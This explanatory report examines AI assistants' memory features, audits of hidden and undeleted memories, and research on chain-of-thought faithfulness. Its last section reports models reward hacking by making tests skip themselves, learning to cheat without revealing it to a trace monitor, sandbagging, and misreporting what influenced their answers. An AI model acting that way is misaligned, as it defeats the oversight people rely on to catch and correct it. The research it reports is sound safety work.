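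In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, the reviewer discovered from the summary that Gemini had confused their real interests with subjects they had raised only to test it. Google officially restricts the feature to adult subscribers in the United States who use Gemini in English. But the reporter in Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* opened it with a free account, and Infobae reports that it also worked outside the United States, though only in a browser.

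Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, uses both a list of saved memories and the chat history, much as ChatGPT did in 2025. As of February 2026, Microsoft states that Copilot saves key information from conversations automatically. Users can also ask it to remember something, and it then displays the notice "Memory updated". They can delete saved memories, but Microsoft explains that Copilot also merges related ones and updates old details by itself. An entry may therefore combine things that the user mentioned months apart. A notice to administrators from Microsoft (2025), last revised on 1 September 2026, describes how Copilot also uses earlier chats to personalise its answers. Users can switch this off.

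Microsoft's Bing once had a memory feature meant to let people edit their profiles. Mikhail Parakhin, whom Willison quotes, recalled that the team hid the profiles after users took offence at them.

### What appears beside an answer

To learn what the system retrieved, the user needs more than a memory page, namely something attached to the answer itself.

When Claude searches past conversations, the search appears in the chat as a tool call. Willison preferred this to ChatGPT's design because he wants to know as much as possible about what enters the context and anticipate its effects. If the parent asked for productivity advice and saw Claude search for "ADHD", they would know straight away that something had gone wrong.

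But the design helps only with information the model has to look up. The summary Anthropic added in 2025 was in the context from the start, so users saw no search when the model used it. For the current version, Anthropic promises visible searches and links to the past chats an answer refers to, but it describes no similar way to see which saved topics an answer drew on. Searching past chats also requires a paid plan, while saved memory is included in the free one.

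ChatGPT may show a list named Sources under an answer. The list can include a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email, and the user can often open the item and correct or delete it. As of October 2026, OpenAI states that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response", so memory may have played a part even when the list is empty. ChatGPT also omits the list when someone shares a conversation through a link. If the parent sent such a link to a journalist or a consumer organisation, the recipient would see the odd advice but not the item that might explain it, unless the parent added a screenshot of the list.

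Google promises less. A "Previous chats" label should appear below an answer if Gemini has used past chats, but Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label may occasionally be wrong. For connected apps, Google wrote in January 2026 that Gemini "will try to" reference or explain the information it used, and its product page still had this wording in July. Because Google promises only an attempt, a user who gets no explanation can't conclude that Gemini used no personal information.

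Google suggests that the user can then ask Gemini for more information, but the reply may be as hard to check as ChatGPT's explanation of the Half Moon Bay sign. Willison could confirm that his home town was in the profile, but not that the profile had caused the sign.

### Hiding an entry and deleting it

When the parent finds the false entry in ChatGPT's memory summary, they may have the option "Don't mention this again". According to OpenAI, this reduces future references to the information but doesn't remove it from the chat, file or email it came from. That may be all a user wants for a painful subject, such as a former partner, but it is a poor remedy for a false statement because the source of the mistake is still there.

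Removing information from ChatGPT usually takes more than one deletion. Deleting the chat about the child's symptoms may not delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. The option "Delete and turn off memory" clears everything in the summary at once but leaves past chats in place. If the parent later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, possibly with the same mistake. Even with memory off, OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

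Gemini has a similar problem with connected apps. As of March 2026, Google tells users that to remove information Gemini took from an app, they need to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. If they skip either step, Gemini may find the information again. Deleting an email may take days to affect Gemini's answers. Correcting Gemini can also fail. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who says they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

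Deleting a conversation with Claude no longer deletes the memories drawn from it. The older memory summary dropped information from a conversation within 24 hours of the user deleting it, but the newer memory topics stay until the user deletes them individually.

Deleting an entry can also destroy evidence needed for a complaint. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. Anthropic states that when an organisation uses Claude, the system doesn't log individual members' edits to their memories. A parent who plans to complain should copy the entry before deleting it.

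### Testing what made the difference

None of the four products shows which memory changed an answer. They differ in what they show about storage and retrieval, and in how easily a user can test whether a memory affected an answer.

| Product and date | Stored | Retrieved | Influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | A summary that may omit details; a list of saved memories for those who have the older version | Sources under some answers, possibly incomplete | No display; users can compare temporary chats with and without memory |
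| Claude, August 2026 | Separate topics that users can read, edit and delete | Visible searches and links for past chats | No display; users can pause memory, or delete one topic, and ask again |
| Gemini, November 2026 | A summary with a dated history of changes; connected apps hold further material | A "Previous chats" label that may be wrong; an attempt to explain the use of connected apps | No display; users can regenerate an answer without personalisation |
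| Microsoft 365 Copilot, September 2026 | Saved memories, which Copilot merges and updates | The "Memory updated" notice covers saving only | No display; users can switch off personalisation and ask again |

ChatGPT's temporary chats allow a fairly clean comparison of answers with and without memory. The user chooses at the start whether the chat may use existing memories, and the chat adds no new ones unless the user saves it. The parent could ask for productivity advice in several temporary chats with memory and several without. Gemini's button for retrying an answer without personalisation is quicker, but a single pair of answers may differ by chance.

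A user can test the effect of one entry only if the product stores entries separately. A Claude user could switch off the search of past chats, then ask the same question several times before and after deleting one topic, keeping a copy of it. With ChatGPT's synthesised memory, the parent can ask for a correction to the sentence about attention difficulties, but the profile may contain the same mistake in a part that the summary doesn't show. If the advice stayed the same, the parent wouldn't know whether the mistake had never affected it or was still in the profile.

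## How much of the stored memory do users actually see?

The parent in the ADHD case can read the memory page but has nothing to compare it with. To measure what a page leaves out, an auditor has to know everything the user told the assistant and have another way to find out what the assistant kept. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, met the first requirement by using invented users, so that everything they told the assistants was known.

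### Invented users with unusual details

Jarin and colleagues wrote two personas, each with 83 attributes in eleven categories, from blood type and credit score to favourite food and past bankruptcies. A language model then wrote about thirteen conversations for each persona, in which the persona asked for help with a task, such as an email or a budget, and mentioned some of the attributes along the way. The researchers added typos and unfinished sentences to some messages, and the personas never asked the assistant to remember anything. In June and July 2026, the researchers ran these conversations through free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They had also planned to test Meta AI and Perplexity, but both dropped their long-term memory during the study.

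The second problem is that an assistant can be right about someone without having stored the fact. In a New York Times column reprinted in The Indian Express, the writer asked ChatGPT and Gemini what they had worked out about him that he had never told them. They correctly put him in his early forties, largely because he never asked about late-night activities. They also guessed his income level, partly from the German car he repairs and the nanny contract he had drafted with a chatbot's help. If an auditor used a persona like this man, a correct answer about his age would be weak evidence that the assistant had stored it.

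How much a correct answer proves depends on a ratio:

P(correct answer | stored) / P(correct answer | not stored)

Suppose an assistant answers correctly 90 percent of the time when it has stored a fact. A guess about whether the user belongs to a union might be right half the time, so a correct answer is only 1.8 times as likely if the assistant stored the fact, which is weak evidence that it did. But a guess at a random nine-digit number succeeds about once in a billion tries, so a correct answer nearly proves that the system kept the number somewhere.

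Jarin and colleagues therefore chose values that were rare but plausible, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how unlikely some of these values were compared with common alternatives. Security researchers call such values canaries. Canaries work well for names, numbers and illnesses, but less well for attributes with only a few possible values, such as marital status, because none of the values is very unusual.

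### What the display left out

Before looking for the attributes, the auditors deleted the chat history but kept the memory, so the assistants couldn't search the old conversations. They then read the memory page, asked the general question "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute separately, telling the assistant to give the exact value if it remembered it. The table shows how many of the 83 attributes each method found. Jarin and colleagues give most of these results as percentages, and the last figure for Replika follows from their average for all five assistants.

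| Assistant, June and July 2026 | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 83 attributes (39.8 percent). ChatGPT revealed 26 (31.3 percent) in reply to the general question and 59 (71.1 percent) in reply to the specific questions. Another eight attributes did not come up in reply to the specific questions but appeared on the page or in reply to the general question. ChatGPT therefore demonstrably had 67 of the attributes, and the page showed just under half of them.

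On average across the five assistants, the page showed 17.2 of the 34.8 attributes that the specific questions revealed, or about half. The paper's abstract gives the average gap as around 20 percent because it measures the difference of 17.6 attributes as a share of all 83 attributes (21.2 percent). That figure therefore doesn't mean that a typical page showed four-fifths of what the assistant had stored.

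The average combines very different products. Gemini showed nothing because Google had not yet introduced its Memory summary, so users had no page that could mislead them. Copilot had a page for managing memories, but it showed none of the attributes, while the specific questions revealed 29. A user who checked that page would have been falsely reassured. Claude had no gap on this measure because the page and the specific questions each revealed 21 attributes, though the two sets differed slightly. The three methods together found 26, so five were missing from the page.

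No page showed the most sensitive identifiers, such as passport and social security numbers. Replies to the general question mostly covered demographics and family. ChatGPT had kept far more, including 91 percent of the health attributes and all of the financial ones. Claude kept the least overall but also had every financial attribute.

Specific questions drew the most information from these systems, but they are little help in finding mistakes because the user has to know what to ask about. A parent without attention problems has no reason to ask whether the assistant remembers them having any. Even the right question can fail. ChatGPT gave the true value in only 35 percent of its answers to specific questions, although those answers revealed 71 percent of the attributes at least once. When the auditors asked about an attribute that ChatGPT could produce, they therefore got it only about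 half the time, and the result varied between repeated runs or between the two personas. An assistant that says it remembers nothing about a subject may still reveal something if the user asks again.

GPT-4.1 judged the answers by comparing them with the persona's true details, and it didn't count an invented value as a disclosure. It was right 99 percent of the time on 500 answers that two people had also labelled. The small sample is a bigger weakness than the judging errors. Two personas can't represent ChatGPT's users, and few people mention a bankruptcy, a passport number and an abortion within thirteen conversations. The counts are better for comparing what the page shows with what the questions reveal than for estimating how much a typical person's page omits.

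Anthropic and OpenAI have moved more users to new memory designs since the test, so the gaps for Claude and ChatGPT may now be different.

A correct answer shows that the system could still access the information, but not where it was stored. It might have been in a hidden profile, or in a copy of a deleted chat that the provider hadn't yet removed. Deleting the chats could also have changed the memory being tested. If the test accounts still had Claude's older summary, which dropped information from deleted conversations within a day, Claude may have stored more than 26 attributes before the auditors deleted anything.

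### What survives deletion

In a further test, Jarin and colleagues deleted the memories as well as the chats, using the controls available to ordinary users. They waited 48 hours before asking the specific questions again, because providers warn that deletion can take time. The figures below are the share of answers that gave the true value. The first Replika figure again follows from the paper's average.

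| Assistant | Chats deleted, memory kept | Chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |

These percentages are shares of answers, not of attributes. ChatGPT may have retained more than 26.7 percent of the attributes if it answered inconsistently, as it had before. The details it retained included one persona's drug use, a bowel disease and an estrangement from parents.

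Lucky guesses probably explain little of this. Claude and Gemini were asked the same questions and almost never gave the true value after deletion, although they may also be less willing to guess. Deleting the memories made hardly any difference with Copilot. Either the control didn't delete the copy Copilot was using, or 48 hours was too short for the deletion to take effect. Repeating the test after a month or two would help distinguish slow deletion from no deletion.

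Gemini's result also casts some doubt on its row in the first table. The auditors found no working option for deleting Gemini's memories, so they repeated the procedure for deleting chats, and this time the rate fell from 10.3 percent to zero. One explanation is that the 25 attributes they had found earlier came from chats that Google was still removing. Gemini's apparent hidden memory would then have been partly a delay in deletion. Such a delay would still matter to someone who deletes a conversation and hands the laptop to a relative the same evening.

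Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five assistants disclosed information after deletion. For Gemini, after ordinary conversations, this conclusion rests on other kinds of prompt, because direct questions recovered nothing. Their broader point that users can't rely on the delete button is best supported for ChatGPT, Copilot and Replika.

### What the visible entries contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figure of 96 percent unrequested entries, used real accounts, which can show what an assistant writes about real people in a way that invented personas can't. Eighty ChatGPT users, mostly from the United States and Europe, used their legal right to obtain a copy of their data and donated it to the researchers. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. The copies recorded every time the model called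 the "bio" tool to save a note, so the researchers could trace each note to the message that prompted it.

The study found 2,050 entries from 65 of its 80 donors and none from the other fifteen. These entries belong to the older list of saved memories, which users could open and read, so the study describes the visible part of the memory. It records entries as they were written, and some donors may have deleted theirs later.

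The 96 percent figure comes from a keyword search. Dash and colleagues looked for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "save" in the messages that triggered entries, and found a request in only 84 cases. Their listed examples are all in English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. But even if it missed as many as it found, ChatGPT would still have created more than nine in ten entries unprompted.

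Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the entries by content. It found personal data as defined by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in 28 percent of entries, and data from the law's specially protected categories in 7 percent. Health was the most common of these categories. Of the 65 people, 59 had personal data in their entries and 35 had specially protected data, according to the workshop version of the paper (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's policy at the time was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

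To check the model, two researchers labelled a sample of 100 entries by hand. They agreed with each other on 88 percent of the labels, but with the model on only 74 percent, so the 28 percent figure is rough. It may also be too low under the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. That could include almost any entry tied to a named account.

The labels for psychological content are more reliable, with 96 percent agreement between the researchers and 93 percent with the model. By these labels, 52 percent of the entries contained information about the user's mind. Much of this information is not very intimate, since the category includes preferences and goals, and about three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire of some kind. One entry, for example, is about a user who describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas. Others are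 more personal, such as an entry about a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions.

To test whether memories were grounded in what users had said, Dash and colleagues calculated what fraction of each entry's words appeared somewhere in the user's past messages or in earlier memories. By this measure, 84 percent of the memories were grounded, which is the most reassuring finding. When they compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47 percent.

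An entry can score perfectly on this measure and still be false. If the parent writes "my son has difficulty concentrating", the entry "has difficulty concentrating" matches the message word for word but is about the wrong person. Including earlier memories adds another problem, because an earlier mistake then counts as support for a later one.

Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. It gave a low rating, for example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Some of the low ratings were undeserved, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Without correcting for this, the two lowest groups total about 185 entries, or nearly three for each user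 with stored memories.

The donors could have found these entries on their memory pages. Stored memory can also contain entries that somebody else planted, and a user may have no reason to look for those.

### Testing whether an entry changed an answer

Even if the parent finds the false entry and compares answers with and without it, they still need a rule for what counts as an influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule, though for information supplied alongside a question, not for stored memory. The tester gets one answer with the information and four without it, keeping everything else the same. Let c be the number of those four answers that match what the information suggests.

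- The information was influential if the answer given with it follows the suggestion and c is 0 or 1.
- It was not influential if that answer doesn't follow the suggestion, or if c is 3 or 4.
- If the answer follows the suggestion and c is 2, the test is undecided.

Zhou and colleagues asked questions with short factual answers, which are easy to match. For advice, the tester must first choose something to count, such as whether the answer treats the user as having attention problems. The person counting shouldn't know which version produced each answer.

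Suppose the parent collects twenty answers of each kind, and 14 of those with the entry assume attention problems, against 3 of those without it. The rates are 0.70 and 0.15, a difference of 0.55. The standard error, which measures how far such a difference typically strays by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.13

The difference is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only five answers of each kind, a result of 3 against 1 gives a difference of 0.40 and a standard error of about 0.28, which is not enough to rule out chance.

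Removing one entry at a time can miss an influence when entries overlap. If the store contains both "has difficulty concentrating" and "struggles to focus at work", deleting either one may leave the advice unchanged, even if the advice depends on at least one of them being there. The tester has to notice that the entries overlap and remove both together.

Asking the assistant what it relied on would be much quicker. Zhou and colleagues had eleven leading models end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on, then compared these statements with the removal test. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models reported this in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 percent, but it also reported relying on the suggestion in 65 percent of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Results for stored memories might differ, but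 there's no obvious reason to expect the models' statements to be more accurate.

Several recent studies have compared answers written with and without memories, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to ordinary use. In that study, 87 people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories about the person and another with none. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the one without in 41.9 percent. When the model was instructed to use personal details wherever it could, they preferred the answer with memory in 34.6 percent of comparisons and the one without in 49.3 percent.

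So memory often changed the answer without improving it. The result doesn't show how often memory matters in general, because the researchers picked the fifteen of each person's hundred pairs that they expected to differ most because of memory. They also ran the test outside ChatGPT's own memory system and removed all nine memories at once. Participants' preferences weren't very stable either. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68 percent of the time.

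*ConMem* (2026) isolates a single memory by having the model answer the same question with and without it. Another model then checks whether the memory was used and whether it changed the answer. *Memadapter* (2026) counts correct answers that become incorrect once the model receives accurate, relevant memories, a harm that fixing every false entry would not prevent.

These experiments control what the model receives, which users of a commercial product can't fully do. An earlier study, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), tested ChatGPT itself. For its questionnaire, ChatGPT users uploaded their memory and asked ChatGPT a fixed set of questions, each in a new chat. The answers were shaped by the users' real accounts, including any part of the memory that the users can't see.

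In *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Behnam (2026) proves that if a system retrieves the same number of memories every time, as many do, its provider can't skip the experiments and work out each memory's effect from records of which memories were retrieved and how well the answers turned out. Suppose a system retrieves two memories for each answer and gets 70 percent of its answers right, whichever two it retrieves. It might be right 50 percent of the time without memory, with each memory adding 10 points, or 90 percent of the time without memory, with each memory subtracting 10. Both explanations fit the records, and a million more answers with two memories each wouldn't distinguish them. Retrieving one memory at a time would, because the first explanation predicts 60 percent accuracy and the second predicts 80.

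Behnam checked 55 configurations of standard memory tests and found that the records were never enough to determine the value of even one memory. He proposes varying how many memories the system retrieves and including relevant ones it has seldom used. On one set of questions, this raised the share of memories with a measurable value from almost zero to about 80 percent, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) also randomises which memories reach the model, and warns that this would give some users worse answers. Both methods estimate a memory's average effect over many questions, so a provider could use them to find entries that tend to do harm, but not to determine whether one entry changed the advice that one parent received.

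*MemoSync* (2026), an experimental tool for programmers who work with AI coding agents, already shows users how memory influenced the agent's work. It labels each memory supplied to the agent, and the label can indicate that the memory shaped the work, that it had no visible effect or that the agent violated it. The labels are based on the agent's own citations or on a model's reading of the exchange afterwards. Neither method runs the task again without the memory, so "shaped" is an informed guess.

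The most obvious way for users to run the test is to delete the entry and ask again. Given the results on deletion, this is unreliable with ChatGPT, Copilot and Replika, because the system may still have the information when it answers.

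## Does the reasoning a model writes out show how it decided?

A parent who can't rely on the delete button might look for signs of the false entry in the assistant's reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). A mention there is stronger evidence that the entry affected the advice if the trace is closely tied to the computation that produced the advice.

### Why hard problems leave a written trail

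A language model writes one token at a time, and the computation for each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains why this design makes a model write out some of its reasoning. Results from a late layer can reach an early one only as text, which the model reads when it writes the next token. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass through the layers must therefore use the written reasoning as working memory.

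Suppose the parent asks for a weekly plan that fits six deadlines around school runs and a colleague's holiday. The model may be unable to do this in one pass, and if so, its written reasoning has to contain intermediate results that the plan depends on. But getting from "has difficulty concentrating" to "work in short blocks" takes a single easy association, which the model can make without writing anything down.

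Models also write out many steps they could have skipped, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud. They find it useful but not robust, since changes in training could override it. They add that even on hard tasks, the text may contain only part of the relevant reasoning.

Training does not ensure that a model's written reasoning will name what caused its output. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader usually scores only the result. A trace that mentions the ADHD entry and one that recommends short blocks because "many people find them helpful" lead to the same advice, so they get the same score. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a stated reason matches what produced the output.

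### Planting a cause

It's hard to check whether a trace includes the real cause of an answer when nobody knows that cause. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced a known cause by adding prompt features that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options. These features changed models' answers without appearing in the explanations.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated their test on twelve open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The procedure has four steps:

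1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Say it picks B.
2. The model gets the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the case counts as influenced. The tester discards all other cases.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the trace of each influenced case and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

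The score is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = influenced cases whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also looked at models that had learned during reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher score. These models' traces mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

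Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. He scored these cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search accepted any reasoning trace with a matching phrase and passed the rest to a panel of three models.

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search and panel | Difference in points |
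|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
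| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, even for the same model: DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in their test and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The choice of judge alone changes Qwen3.5-27B's rate by more than 30 points, so no single figure should be read as a model's true faithfulness. Model size explained almost none of the variation between models.

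How often traces acknowledged a hint varied widely with the kind of hint. With Claude as judge, the rate in influenced cases was 79.4 percent for a leaked answer key and 53.9 percent for a professor's opinion. It was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for a hint telling the model that it had chosen a certain answer "in a previous conversation". Of the six hints, this one most resembles a stored memory. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model reported harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. An assistant's memory normally reaches the model as helpful background, so the parent's entry may be the kind of influence that traces mention least.

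Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, drawn from twelve open-weight models. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer, and in 11.8 percent it acknowledged the hint in neither. Many products show users only a summary of the trace or none of it, so the parent can't see most of these acknowledgements.

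### Is an omission a false account?

In the hint test, an answer can move from B to C for reasons unrelated to the hint's content, because any extra text may change a close decision. Young ran each version of a question once, so this may explain some of the cases he counted as influenced. In those cases, a trace that doesn't give the hint as a reason would be correct. The removal test by Zhou and colleagues guards against this better because they generated four answers without the information.

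Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise the more basic objection that the hint test treats an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A model's computation is spread over billions of numbers, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. To show the difference, they ran other tests on traces that had failed the hint test.

One test replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20 percent of the failed traces in many settings, and for up to 60 percent with one small model. Another test adjusts the model's weights so that it unlearns a single reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the failed traces that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

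These results show that the written steps often affect the answer, but a step can do so without naming what prompted it. Zaman and Srivastava's analysis suggests how, because hints that a trace never mentioned still affected the answer partly through the trace. In the ADHD case, the entry might shift the whole line of reasoning towards distraction and short tasks. The reasoning would then lead to the advice, but the parent still couldn't tell from it that an entry about attention had prompted it.

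Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for the same question and measured how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. For a professor's opinion, one model reached almost 90 percent with sixteen traces. This sounds reassuring, but a low rate per trace is enough to produce it. If each trace has a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen does so is

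1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

An investigator who can rerun the request should therefore collect several traces, because one may mention an influence that the others omit. The parent usually has only one trace. For some hints, including answers hidden in the formatting of the question, extra traces made little difference, so rerunning the request seems unlikely to reveal those influences.

### What a reader can work out

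In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a post by OpenAI researchers, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that complete faithfulness is the wrong target. They imagine a model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 and doesn't write it down while doing long multiplication. Its trace isn't fully faithful, because it omits a step of the computation. But a reader who also knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can easily follow the calculation. The trace is therefore fully monitorable, because a reader can reliably predict from it whatever they need to know about the model's behaviour.

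Monitorability can fail because the information isn't in the trace or because the reader can't understand it, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores traces on coverage and legibility. Monitorability also depends on what the reader is trying to find out. A reader can fill in a missing step of the multiplication from general knowledge, but can't fill in "the memory store says this user has difficulty concentrating" that way. The same trace could therefore be monitorable for arithmetic errors but useless for finding a false memory.

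The best evidence for reading traces concerns cheating, which models often reveal in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model in training that had to complete unfinished software until it passed a set of tests. Sometimes it passed without doing the work, for instance by making the tests skip themselves. OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, to read the record of each attempt and flag cheating. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the trace as well as the actions, because the traces often contained the plan in plain words, such as "Let's hack". The advantage should grow with the size of the task, because a sentence announcing a deliberate flaw is much easier to find than the flaw itself in 10,000 lines of code.

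Korbak and colleagues list other examples, including a trace in which the model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. They describe monitorability as an opportunity that developers could easily lose. More reinforcement learning might make traces less readable. New designs might let models do long reasoning in internal numbers, without needing to write it out. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

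In April 2026, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released test sets and code, and added results to the published safety reports for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They also promised results for future reasoning models as long as trace monitoring remains important to OpenAI's safety strategy. Many of these tests work like the hint experiment. The model attempts a problem several times with and without some added influence, and a monitor must recognise the influence from the trace.

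They also show that such a score can easily mislead. In a test where the added influence should lead a model to underperform on purpose, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. But the model had often stopped underperforming, and the monitor was marked down for finding no motive behind ordinary errors. Guan and colleagues now use some of the attempts to decide whether there is an effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, too few usable cases remained late in the run to report a score.

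### Necessary steps with missing causes

In most demonstrations of unfaithful traces, the model could have answered without reasoning, so the trace might have been a justification for a decision already made. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that traces can be monitored when the model needs them to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim.

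In their main example, a model chooses among ten thyroid conditions, using a patient's laboratory values and other details. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. Then they deleted one detail, such as the patient's sex, and compared about a thousand or more answers with and without it. From these they calculated

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

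Here p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the detail and p₀ is the rate without it. Suppose the detail is the patient's sex and the rates are 50 and 40 percent. Of every 50 correct diagnoses, the model could have reached 40 without knowing the patient's sex but needed it for the other ten, so R is 0.20. At least 20 percent of the reasoning traces behind correct diagnoses should then use the patient's sex.

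The average R was 19 percent for sex and 24 percent for an item in the record about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The reasoning in the traces almost never used either detail. These are minimum rates for a whole set of answers, so the method can't identify which diagnoses the detail affected.

Bürger and colleagues found that sex and the thyroxine item influenced the answer mostly through the written reasoning, although the reasoning gave no sign of it. They tested whether the model had instead worked through the laboratory values in writing and added the effect of the detail only at the last moment. They took traces written without the detail and inserted it at the point where the model had settled on its answer, leaving the preceding reasoning unchanged. This reproduced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine item.

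The main results come from a model with eight billion parameters, and the largest model tested had 31 billion, probably far fewer than the models behind leading assistants. The tasks were also harmless. Bürger and colleagues still expect traces to reveal behaviour that itself takes many consecutive steps, such as working out a plan. Monitoring was close to perfect in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which probably involved such behaviour. If this is right, traces are better for catching schemes than biases. A false memory acts like a bias because it needs no plan, and a few words in the context can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

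### When training rewards reassuring text

If a monitor can find cheating in a trace, a developer may want to use it during training to lower the score of any attempt whose trace looks suspicious. The model can then raise its score either by stopping cheating or by cheating without writing anything the monitor recognises. The score is the same either way, so training may reinforce both.

OpenAI tried this in its 2025 experiment. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly, but it still cheated, and the monitor now missed almost all of it. In one attempt, the model discussed possible causes of a software error at length in its trace, then changed a test so that it would pass automatically. The monitor could read only the trace. One that could also see the edited test might have caught the change, so the result shows how useful the trace was,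 not whether the cheating could be detected by other means. Despite the modest improvement in the model's behaviour, OpenAI concluded that developers shouldn't put strong pressure on traces.

Less direct pressure may have a similar effect. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers can make its reasoning more pleasant too. Korbak and colleagues also point out that if human raters see traces, their preferences can influence later training. So even if a developer never scores traces, the traces may still look better than the reasoning behind them.

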